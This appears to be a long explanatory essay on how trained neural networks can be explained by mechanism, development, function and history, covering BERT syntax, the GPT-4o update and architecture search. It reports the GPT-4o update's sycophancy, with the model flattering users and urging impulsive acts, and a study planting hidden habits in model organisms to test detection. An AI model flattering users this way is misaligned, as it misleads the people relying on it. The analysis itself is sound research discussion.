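| Treatment of the structure | Error in predicting hidden words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

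Encouraging the structure made it form earlier, and the jump in grammatical ability also came earlier. Suppressing it throughout training prevented both. This is much better evidence than the timing alone, because the experimenters changed the mechanism and the behaviour changed too. However, encouraging the structure did not improve the model's final grammatical ability, and it made the model considerably worse at its main task.

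Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. That seems too strong, since the suppressed models still scored 67 per cent, when guessing would score 50. They also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty may also have done more than block the structure. The subject and object of a hidden verb are good clues to the verb, and a model penalised for attending to them loses information that it might have used in some other way.

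The timing of the suppression also mattered. Under constant suppression, the models' error fell sharply at about step 6,000, apparently because they had learned another strategy. When the experimenters lifted the penalty well before then, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, but when they lifted it well afterwards, the abrupt rise did not occur. Models released from the penalty during the change of strategy performed worst. The small advantage from brief suppression disappeared with longer training.

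### The same habit by seven kinds of training

To test interpretability methods, researchers often plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the methods find it. Such models are called model organisms, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the result of such a test depends heavily on how the experimenter planted the behaviour.

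The researchers used three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. In six of their seven training methods, they further trained a finished model on sample conversations, documents with the habit woven in, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without unrelated data. In the seventh, they added the habit to the data for one stage of the model's original post-training. They made 61 models from two small open ones, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Almost all showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the version that had picked up the same habit in the original post-training.

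The team then looked for the habits with four methods. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's internal activity. Success varied widely among models that behaved alike. Habits from the original post-training were usually among the hardest to find, at least for the oracles and one other method. Otherwise, how the training methods ranked depended on the habit, the base model and the detection method. Mixing in unrelated data, which should have made a habit harder to find, made the oracles clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons and clearly more accurate in two others.

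The team also trained new models on conversations produced by the first set. The oracles identified the habit in the new models 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent in the originals.

Models that behave the same can therefore differ internally, and their development accounts for some of the difference. However, a lower detection rate does not necessarily mean a different mechanism. The oracles examined activity on prompts that did not trigger the habit, where the same mechanism might leave a weaker trace after one kind of training than after another. Chance differences in the order of the training data do not seem to explain the results, because reordering the data changed little. But Szablewski and colleagues tested this only with the cake habit, which the methods seldom found anyway.

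The study gives researchers reason to distrust a method's explanations of habits nobody planted if the method has only succeeded with planted habits. The habits in the study were simple and the models had only about a billion weights, so it is unclear how large the problem is in bigger models.

### What recurs from run to run

Some parts of a model's development are much more regular. An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it by counting. For example, a two-word model estimates the chance of "iguana" after "that" by dividing the number of times "that iguana" occurs in its text by the number of times "that" occurs. Trott reports that a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and colleagues compared small language models with n-gram models throughout training. At about step 1,000, the language models' predictions most resembled plain word frequencies. Later they most resembled two-word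 counts, then three-, four- and five-word counts. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence of a similar order across model sizes and architectures.

So a model that ends up rotating curves to break lines probably began by behaving much like a table of word frequencies. This order makes sense under the training objective, because predicting common words reduces the error quickly before the model has learned anything else, and longer contexts help only once it has learned to use them.

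Trott also describes work by Fehlauer and colleagues on models that differ in their random seeds. At first the models had learned almost nothing. Their predictions then became sharply more alike, diverged, and slowly converged again, though small models did little of this final converging. Trott found a similar pattern in his own work on when models prefer "I gave him the ball" to "I gave the ball to him". He speculates that models first agree because they have all learned the same simple word counts, then diverge as they generalise in different ways, and finally approach the same account of language.

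The same kind of mechanism usually recurs, but its exact parts can differ. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of circuits across checkpoints and model sizes in which the overall mechanisms stayed much the same while the neurons involved kept changing. Rivière and Trott found that the layer containing the most important heads for ambiguous words differed between seeds. An explanation of development should therefore describe the mechanism at a level that repeats. A claim about one numbered head may describe an accident of a single run, so it is better to make a claim that researchers can test on other runs, such as that training on this text produces heads that link an ambiguous word to its cue.

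### Whether studying training is worth the trouble

Following dozens of runs costs far more than examining one finished model, but Biderman and colleagues argue that AI research needs it. They criticise the habit of correcting problems after training, which they call "fix it in post", after film crews who leave mistakes for the editors. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men as chief executives, the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to be able to predict a model's properties before a run ends, then correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that produces the properties they want. Of these, only predicting overall error is routine so far.

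Biderman and colleagues answer four opposing views. Some engineers say that experiments, benchmarks and patches are enough as long as systems improve. Biderman and colleagues reply that patches often fail to carry over to the next system and give no warning of new failures. Sceptics think networks are too complicated or too random for theory. The paper points out that partial regularities already help people plan training runs, and that thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with random processes. Others expect AI systems to take over the research, whether or not people can follow it. The paper answers that this could produce better models without anyone understanding why those models fail. Finally, some people who work on safety say they can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but blame the reliance on them for recurring failures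 such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

The reply to the sceptics is the strongest, because the n-gram stages are the sort of regularity the sceptics said would not exist. The engineers' objection is stronger than Biderman and colleagues acknowledge, because a developer who knows where a behaviour came from doesn't always know how to change it. Biderman and colleagues themselves give the example of a developer who wants a certain share of the people in pictures of a profession to be women. Using that share in the training data is not enough, and no known training method produces the intended result. They also give little evidence that studying training would have prevented jailbreaks.

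### How far training resembles growing up

Networks pass milestones in training, much as children do in learning language, and some networks also seem to have sensitive periods, when experience has effects that it would not have later. Many young songbirds that hear no adult song in their first months sing abnormally for life. Similarly, the BERT models that spent too long under the penalty never showed the usual abrupt rise in syntactic attention. These models had also trained for less time without the penalty, so Chen and colleagues compared models exactly 50,000 steps after lifting it, and the findings held.

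Some traits may have no sensitive period, though. ResNet-50 recovered after going four epochs without its usual burst of selectivity. The earliest stage isn't always the most sensitive, either. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that language models memorise text most readily about 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training, even though the models have more unused capacity before that. This may be because a model has to know some language before it can store a passage.

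A biologist can raise two sibling birds in different conditions, but can't return one of them to its tenth day and raise it again. Researchers can do this with a network by resuming training from a checkpoint. They can also train two copies of the checkpoint in different ways. The copies share their whole past, so any difference beyond numerical noise comes from the training after the checkpoint. Researchers can also rerun the training from the beginning with the same seed and the same data in the same order. To repeat a run exactly, they need to stop the hardware from rounding sums differently each time. If they start from a checkpoint, they also need to have saved more than the weights, including the running averages that methods such as Adam keep.

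Networks also start with much less built in than animals do. Young gulls remove eggshells before they have laid an egg, and their genes presumably contribute to that. A network's random starting weights contain no inherited programme for breaking lines or attending to the subject of a verb. Its architecture and training method make some solutions easier to reach than others, but when the same mechanism appears from many random starts, the explanation has to lie in the architecture, training method, training objective and data. Post-training, however, begins with a model that already has habits, so researchers should check the last pretraining checkpoint for a behaviour before attributing it to post-training.

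## Asking what the behaviour is for

A history of training can show when a habit appeared and which data produced it without showing what the habit is for. Biologists who ask what a gull's habit is for want to know which of its past effects explain why it spread. People who ask this about a trained system may mean the effect that training reinforced, the effect that the developer intended, or the effect that keeps the system in use and leads people to copy it. These are often the same. For example, the developers of a spam filter want it to catch spam, train it to do so, and keep their customers if it does. In April 2025, however, the three effects differed at OpenAI.

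### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI post-trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

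Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted sycophancy. The Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the designers wanted a personality that was useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and that these qualities can have unintended side effects.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and the old one to others. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It changed its mind after two days of monitoring. Late on Sunday it altered the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

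| Meaning of "for" | Answer for the sycophantic replies |
|---|---|
| What training reinforced | Getting a thumbs-up, among other things |
| What the developer intended | Nothing, since the Model Spec discouraged them |
| What kept the version in use | Pleasing users may have helped it to launch; once it was out, the same behaviour got it withdrawn |

The last row is the least certain. The A/B test compared whole versions, and the new version also had fresher data and changes to how it used memory, so users may have liked something other than the flattery. The answer also depends on the period measured. OpenAI admits that it relied too much on short-term feedback, and a reply that gets a thumbs-up today may reduce the user's trust in the company within a month. The whole account comes from the company that made the mistake, though it includes the embarrassing detail that OpenAI overrode its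 own testers.

Saying that the model flattered people "in order to keep them hooked" conflates the three. OpenAI's account gives some reason to think that users' approval shaped the training and the launch, but none to think that anybody planned to hook users with flattery.

### Selected effects and causal roles

Philosophers have argued for decades about what gives a thing a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping seems to be its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. On his account, pumping is the heart's function because it explains why hearts are there, which the noise does not.

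Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander interpreted Wright's "because" historically. On Neander's version, known as the selected-effect theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the animal's ancestors. This explains how a trait can malfunction, since a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping.

Robert Cummins's causal-role theory, from 1975, defines the function of a part as what it contributes to some ability of the larger system, regardless of the part's history. The function depends on which ability someone wants to explain, so even the heart's thump has a function in an account of how doctors detect a faulty valve.

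Biologists need the concepts of both causal role and selected effect, for different questions. Calling a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku "boundary detecting" describes its causal role, which belongs to mechanism. Tinbergen's question about function concerns something closer to a selected effect. A designer's intention is different from both, since an inventor can intend a machine to fly even if neither it nor any machine like it ever does.

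### Whether training can confer a function

On a strict selected-effect theory, only selection can give a trait a function. An ordinary training run doesn't select among whole networks, so training alone can't give a network's behaviour a function in this sense, although a company's choice between finished versions might.

Justin Garson has broadened the selected-effects theory of function so that parts can also acquire functions merely by outlasting their rivals, as when some connections in a brain survive and others disappear. Circuits in a neural network might then have functions too, if they compete with each other.

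Wright's original formula fits training more easily. Gradient descent strengthens a circuit because strengthening it lowers the error, so the finished circuit is there because of what it does. The computer bases each update on how the present network handles real examples, and a long run repeats this many thousands of times, so the circuit's past performance partly explains its present strength. This is true even though each update relies on calculating what a slightly stronger circuit would do before any such circuit has done it.

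Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the idea that a history of learning, like a history of selection, can set a standard for what a thing does. He discusses AlexNet, a network that learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity that occurs when the network processes pictures of pandas comes to cause the answer "panda". Training tends to preserve the weights responsible because the pattern occurs with pictures of pandas. Butlin accepts that AlexNet has the function of classifying images.

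He denies that it has a goal. A heart has a function too, and it isn't an agent. For Butlin, a system has goals only if its learning takes account of what its outputs lead to later. His example is a program that learned to play Atari games by a method called Q-learning, which corrects the program's estimates by

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. R is the reward it has just received, γ makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the next situation. Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a situation where the estimate for the best action is 10. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for the move was 0, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the program raises its estimate even though the move scored nothing. AlexNet can't learn this way because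 its outputs don't affect which picture comes next.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that with the GPT-4o update OpenAI had deployed a model with "different goals than they want for it". In the training that OpenAI describes, the reward signals rate one response at a time. Every word of a reply becomes part of the input for the next word, so the model could learn to choose an opening for the sake of what follows. But OpenAI describes no reward for a reply's effect on the user's next message. By Butlin's standard, the flattery might show a goal that extends to the end of one reply, but it is weak evidence of a longer plan. Adler's point would still hold if he had said "behaviour" instead of "goals".

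Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, claim more for language models. They ask how a model's words could be about the world, instead of being strings to which only people give meaning. Part of their answer is that the model needs a function that a false statement would fail to fulfil. Predicting the next token sets no such standard, since a false sentence may be just what comes next. They call this the model's "proximate" function and contrast it with "ultimate" functions, the broader tasks that a model performs by predicting tokens. (Neither term has Mayr's meaning here.)

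Coelho Mollo and Millière find an ultimate function of the right kind in training on human feedback. People rank a model's answers by norms such as truthfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. The rankings depend partly on how things are in the world, so the model acquires the function of making true statements. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that AI systems arguably undergo selection as much as other artefacts do, given all the design choices that go into them. But they don't rely on this claim, because on some theories of meaning learning alone can give a system the function it needs.

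*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what such a connection to the world achieves if it is not evidence that the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly set understanding aside, so the question challenges the importance of their argument more than the argument itself.

A harder problem is that raters reward what they believe or like, which is not always what is true, so it is unclear why the model's function should be truth rather than approval. Biology has the same puzzle. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which for their ancestors were usually flies, and philosophers still dispute whether the frog's visual signal is about flies or about small dark moving things. Researchers studying a network can look at cases where truth and approval differ. In the GPT-4o update, the behaviour moved towards approval. Truth is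 a more plausible candidate where a program checks the answers, as it can in much of mathematics.

The definition of ultimate functions as goals that a model "is tasked with" achieving also doesn't quite match the argument about feedback. The definition seems to refer to the developer's intention, but the argument depends on what the rewards reinforced. Raters' instructions to prefer honest answers are evidence only of the intention.

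Whether to call an effect reinforced in training a "function" is partly a matter of terminology. When a rat learns to press a lever because pressing brought food, the food explains the pressing, but biologists classify this as a developmental explanation. If training is a network's lifetime, explaining a behaviour by an effect reinforced in training is developmental too. The clearest usage is to call such an effect "what training reinforced" and to keep "function" for the effects that explain why people kept or copied a system.

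### From next-token prediction to failures at ciphers

Knowing what training reinforced can still help predict where a system will fail. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out to make such predictions for language models from the fact that they are trained on autoregression, meaning next-token prediction. They call their approach teleological, from the Greek *telos*, a goal, and model it on biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, so one would expect them to remember places well. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that depend less on stored seeds. Traits that evolved for one way of life can also cause problems in another. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, which is one reason people, who walk on two, get back pain.

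A language model's old problem is predicting Internet text. Given an input, it has to find the output that maximises P(output | input), the probability of the output given that input. By Bayes' rule, the same output maximises

P(input | output) · P(output)

P(output) is how probable the text is in general, and P(input | output) is how probable the input would be if that output were the right one. Some tasks, such as decoding a cipher, have only one right answer. P(input | output) should then be zero for every wrong answer, and it shouldn't matter how common the right answer is. But a network's estimates are imperfect, so wrong answers keep some probability and the more common ones gain an advantage.

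In one test, the coded sentence was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" for "chanted". To see how this could happen, suppose a model rates the code as 50 times as likely if the word is "chanted", but rates the sentence with "changed" as 200 times as common. It will favour "changed" by four to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models would tend to behave as if they did this calculation, not that they carry it out.

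McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text and when the task often appears online. They expected the probability of the input to matter less often. The published version of their paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), tests five models on 11 tasks. The main example is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and that people use online to hide spoilers. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing some words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and very improbable ones by shuffling the result. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the probable sentences and 13 per cent of the very improbable ones.

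The choice of cipher mattered even more. In a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13 places. GPT-4 got at least half the sentences right at each of these and fewer than 3 per cent at any other. When it failed, it sometimes produced a famous line, such as "To be or not to be" for a sentence about a professor of humanities. The team also invented Boar Etruscan, a version of Pig Latin that uses "-uv" instead of "-ay". It is no harder than Pig Latin, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were all much worse at writing it.

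The weaker prediction about inputs also held up. Rare inputs made little difference on most tasks, but a large one when the models had to give a public figure's date of birth, which they could not work out from the name. There were exceptions elsewhere. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, and the probability of the answer had no clear effect on how well it formed acronyms.

Newer training methods soon improved on these scores. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. The preview did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable.

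On other tasks, o1 scored too highly for a difference to show. The researchers therefore made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", and o1 then did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. The model formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it produced far more tokens when using the second letters, which is the rarer task.

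Models have changed greatly since then. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. Scores from 2023 and 2024 can't show whether improbable answers are still harder for such a model. A useful retest would need tasks on which the model makes mistakes, or a count of the tokens it uses while reasoning.

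The prediction was that one case would be harder than another, not that models could not do the task. It also does not support the claim that a model is "just a next-token predictor", because it leaves open what mechanism does the decoding.

### The computational level

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues treat this work as analysis at the computational level. This is the first of David Marr's three levels, and it concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. Marr's example was a cash register. We can understand what it does without opening it, from rules of arithmetic such as that the order of the items doesn't change the total.

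Ku and colleagues think this approach suits AI systems because people wrote the training objective and so know what it is, however obscure the rest of the system is. That is true of pretraining, but much less so of post-training. OpenAI chose every reward signal in the GPT-4o update and still failed to foresee what the signals would reward in combination.

The ideal solution can also be unclear. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4 estimated the probabilities of related events. Probability theory requires certain combinations of such estimates to equal fixed values. For example, the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. Combinations of GPT-4's estimates missed the required values in ways that resembled people's errors. But GPT-4 was pretrained to predict human writing, and people who write about chances make these errors, so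 the same answers might count as a success at the problem the model was trained on. An analyst has to decide which problem is relevant before calling a departure from the ideal a fault.

A computational-level account describes the problem a system solves. It helps explain why a behaviour exists, as a functional explanation in biology does, only when there is evidence that solving the problem helped produce or maintain the behaviour. For example, arithmetic describes what a cash register does even if shops keep it only for its lockable drawer.

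### Testing a claim about function

The direct test of a claim about what training reinforced is to change the objective or the data, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. McCoy and colleagues varied the questions but not the training, so their results could have other explanations. A shift of 13 is common online, but it is also the only shift that restores the original text when applied twice, because the alphabet has 26 letters. That might make it easier for a model. GPT-4's success with shifts of 1 and 3 suggests that this property doesn't fully explain the results. Researchers could settle the question by training two small models on the same text, except that the coded messages would use a shift of 13 for one model and 12 for the other. If frequency explains the difference, the second model should do best at 12.

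The o1 study comes closer to this test, since OpenAI had changed the training, but outsiders don't know everything that OpenAI changed. McCoy and colleagues also count both the improvement and the remaining weakness as support for their approach, attributing the first to training in reasoning and the second to next-token prediction. They may well be right, but the result would be stronger support if they had predicted how much of the weakness would remain.

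Withdrawing the GPT-4o update didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal either, because OpenAI removed all the changes together. A better experiment would train three copies of one checkpoint, giving the signal no weight in the first, a little in the second and more in the third. If the signal caused the sycophancy, the rate of sycophancy should rise with the weight.

Claims about why a system stayed in use need evidence that retraining the model would not provide. A company could offer users two versions that differ only in how readily they flatter, and see which one people return to. It could also record its reasons when it picks a version to release.

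Even a clean retraining experiment can mislead, because a by-product changes along with the thing that caused it. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists about by-products, using the example of the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches under a dome. Any dome on such arches has these spaces, though the mosaics fit them so well that they might seem made for the mosaics. McCoy and colleagues cite the paper as a caution about their own method. Sycophancy could also be a spandrel. Users may reward warmth, and the model may agree too readily because warm replies in its training data usually agree. Removing the thumbs-up signal would then reduce both the warmth and the excessive agreement. To separate them, researchers would have to reward warm replies that disagree with the user and check whether the excessive agreement disappears while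 the warmth remains.

A claim about what a behaviour is for also needs evidence beyond the behaviour itself. If we conclude that a model was trained to flatter people because it flatters them, the flattery is our only evidence. By the same reasoning, the selective neurons in image classifiers would have an important job, but they may be partly left over from early training. Predicting something nobody has yet observed protects against this mistake. Boar Etruscan met that condition because the experimenters had just made it up, and o1 did because OpenAI released it a year after the first version of the predictions.

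Finally, the stated objective may differ from the one applied in training. A developer may ask for honesty while the scoring rule rewards guessing, and raters may follow their instructions only loosely. An investigator therefore needs the reward signals, their weights, and examples of answers that scored well. OpenAI named the signal it added for the GPT-4o update but did not give the signal's weight.

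## Applying the questions to architecture search

Evolutionary architecture search has a population of networks for selection to act on, unlike an ordinary training run. A computer trains many networks, copies the designs of those that perform well and changes the copies slightly. The search meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, so "selection" describes it literally.

### One cycle of regularised evolution

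Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched for networks that sort pictures into categories. Each network is a stack of modules called cells, and the search produces two kinds of cell. A cell has five steps, each of which applies one operation to each of two earlier results and adds the outputs. The operations come from a list of eight that includes convolutions, which detect the same local pattern all over a picture, and pooling, which summarises small patches.

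The search starts with a population of random designs and repeats this cycle:

1. Draw a sample of networks at random from the population.
2. Make the most accurate one the parent, and copy its design.
3. Change one detail of the copy, by swapping an operation or by connecting it to a different earlier result.
4. Train the new network from random weights, and measure its accuracy on pictures kept out of training.
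5. Add it to the population, and remove the oldest network.

Suppose there are five networks, A to E, from oldest to youngest, with accuracies of 91, 88, 90, 86 and 89 per cent. The computer draws B, D and E, and E becomes the parent because it is the most accurate of the three. The computer copies E's design, replaces a pooling operation with a convolution, and trains the result, F, which scores 90 per cent. F replaces A, the oldest network, even though A had the highest score. The population's average accuracy falls from 88.8 to 88.6 per cent.

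A had the best score when it was discarded, but it may have scored well by luck, since training the same design twice gives slightly different results. If the search removed the worst network each time, a lucky one could stay for the whole search and leave many descendants. When the search removes the oldest, a design can last only through copies, and each copy has to train well again. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and in support they report that removal by age did better in an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise in the scores. Discarding A also doesn't lose it, because the program keeps a record of every network and returns the best at the end.

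The real search used a population of 100 and a sample of 25, so the best network in the population becomes the parent in 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent, of cycles. A network in the middle of the ranking has about a two in 100 million chance of becoming the parent in a cycle. Each search trained 20,000 networks and used 450 graphics processors for about a week.

The team ran evolution, random search and reinforcement learning five times each. In reinforcement learning, a separate network proposes designs and earns rewards for accurate ones. Evolution found accurate networks sooner than the other two methods. By the end, reinforcement learning had caught up in accuracy, though its networks needed more computation, and random search was behind both. The best-known evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. NASNet-A, which came from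 reinforcement learning, scored 82.7 per cent at a similar size. A much larger AmoebaNet-A then set a record of 83.9 per cent. Evolution's advantages were therefore its speed and simplicity more than the quality of the networks it found.

### Four answers for AmoebaNet-A

| Question | Answer for AmoebaNet-A | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The trained weights detect and combine patterns in a picture | Altering parts of the trained network |
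| Development | Gradient descent adjusts weights that start out random | Checkpoints and repeated training |
| Function | Features of the design spread if they raised accuracy in the search | The population's record, and retraining with a feature changed |
| Evolutionary history | A random design changed by small steps from parent to child | The search log |

The architecture diagram shows which operations feed into which, but not what the trained network uses them to detect, so it doesn't answer the question about mechanism.

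The answer about function is easier to test here than in gulls. Real and colleagues noticed that cells in the final populations tended to have many connections into the output. The average number was three standard deviations above what random designs would have. They then trained networks that differed in this number and found that accuracy rose with it. Tinbergen's team could show that an eggshell endangers a nest, but could not observe the habit of removing eggshells spreading among the gulls' ancestors. Real and colleagues could see both that the trait was common after selection and that it improved accuracy, which the search selected for.

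That effect was specific because the search used small networks and trained each for only 25 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. AmoebaNet-A's success on ImageNet came later, so it can't explain why the design won the search, though it may explain why people went on to use it.

The search may also have favoured networks that trained quickly, although nobody chose to reward speed. Many computers trained networks at once, and a network that finished sooner could join the population and become a parent sooner. Real and colleagues suspect that this is why the evolved networks needed less computation, but they did not test the idea.

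An investigator can answer the historical question directly from the search log. Biologists infer that kittiwakes lost the habit of removing eggshells by comparing living species, whereas a log can include every ancestor and every dead end. The published outline of regularised evolution uses its record only to count networks and pick the winner, so an investigator should make sure that the record also stores each network's parent. The investigator can then look up a design's ancestry back to its random founder.

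Even a complete log doesn't show which changes mattered. A useless change can spread because it occurred in a design that was good for other reasons. In an earlier search by some of the same researchers, some networks had two consecutive convolutions with no nonlinearity between them, which is equivalent to a single linear operation. To find out whether a change helped, a researcher can take the ancestor in which it first appeared, undo the change, and train both versions several times.

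### When trained weights pass on too

In regularised evolution, only the design passes from parent to child, and each child learns its weights afresh. The earlier search in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) also let children inherit trained weights. The computer repeatedly drew two networks from a population of 1,000, removed the less accurate one and mutated a copy of the other. The child kept its parent's weights wherever the layers still had matching shapes. One mutation changed nothing, so the child just trained for longer, and another reset all the weights.

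Inheritance of this kind is often called Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that offspring inherit what their parents acquire in life. *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes a similar scheme and its practical limits. For example, changing the number of filters in one block of layers can force the next block to start again from random weights because its inherited weights no longer have the right shape.

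The 2017 search averaged 94.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five runs. A run without inherited weights reached 92.2 per cent in the same time, and one that chose parents at random reached 87.3 per cent. Both controls have a weakness. Without inheritance, no network had more than 25,600 training steps, which the team knew was too few to train it fully, so the lower score partly reflects shorter training. The run with random parents mostly produced small networks that trained quickly, and it did only about 1/450 of the computation of a normal run.

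Inherited weights also complicate the question about development. Suppose the winning network recognises wheels. Its checkpoints might show that it could do so from its first training step, because an ancestor with a different design had already learned to. A researcher would have to trace the weights back through the parents to find which network learned the ability in training. The winner's ability would then be explained by its evolutionary history, even though an ancestor acquired it by learning.

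### How learning can guide selection

Learning can influence which designs spread even if offspring inherit nothing that was learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated this with a simulated animal whose brain has 20 possible connections. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements helps it reproduce. Each of its 20 genes sets one connection as present or absent, or leaves it open. During its life the animal tries random settings of the open connections, and stops if it finds the good arrangement.

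An animal with 10 correct genes and 10 open ones has 1,024 arrangements to try. With 15 correct and 5 open, it has only 32, so it will probably succeed sooner. An animal with even one wrong gene will never succeed. Correct genes therefore help before the set is complete, and selection can accumulate them. Without learning, 19 correct genes are no better than none, and evolution without learning never solved the problem in the simulation.

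This is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Houghton stresses in a later commentary that it doesn't require learned information to get back into the genes. Hinton and Nowlan admit that their example is extreme, and say that the effect matters only where evolution would struggle without learning and that biologists don't know how common such cases are. The animal also has to be able to recognise success.

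In the simulation, there was little selection to fix the last few open connections, because learning set them quickly anyway. Regularised evolution should have a similar result. It trains every network before scoring it, so a design scores no higher for building in what 25 passes through the images would teach it. The search should therefore produce designs that learn well but can do almost nothing before training. Here development clearly affects the course of evolution, a possibility that critics of Mayr's distinction said biologists should not rule out.

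### How much a design can do before learning

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, changed the search to reward built-in ability. They tested each design without training its weights, giving every connection the same weight and trying six values of that weight between −2 and 2. The search favoured designs that had few connections and did well on average across the six values. The first networks had no hidden neurons, and mutations added neurons and connections or changed how a neuron responds.

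One task was to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and then balance it. These are average scores over 100 trials:

| Weights | Evolved design | Conventional design |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random value for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| One random value shared by all | 515 | 7 |
| The best single shared value | 723 | 8 |
| Each weight trained separately | 932 | 918 |

The evolved design can do much of the task without training, but it fails when each connection gets its own random value, so it still depends on its weights. The connections encode relationships between inputs and outputs, and these break down if the signs of the weights are inconsistent. Gaier and Ha first tried to evolve networks that worked with separate random weights. They once thought they had succeeded, but a bug had given every connection the same value.

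The networks are small enough to read, so the record of the search also shows how the behaviour evolved. By generation 32, connections from the cart's position pushed the cart back towards the middle of the track, and their interaction with a signal from the pole's speed swung the pole up. By generation 128, further changes kept the pole balanced.

Built-in ability was less impressive on images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an evolved network with the best shared weight got 91.9 per cent right, compared with 99.3 per cent for an ordinary trained network with two convolutional layers. Gaier and Ha point out that conventional architecture search never aimed at built-in ability. So AmoebaNet-A's ability to recognise a particular animal has to come from training, although its design affects how easily training can produce it.

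Much animal behaviour is innate. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of deer mice, whose species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. But the human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain, so it must encode rules for wiring it. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it may favour rules general enough to work in more than one part of the brain.

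Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built an artificial genomic bottleneck. A small network acts as the genome: given the labels of two neurons in a larger network, it outputs the strength of the connection between them. A genome network with about 2,000 parameters generated about 600,000 weights. The larger network then read 94 per cent of MNIST digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98 per cent after ordinary training. A smaller genome network, which compressed the weights 1,038-fold, still gave 79 per cent.

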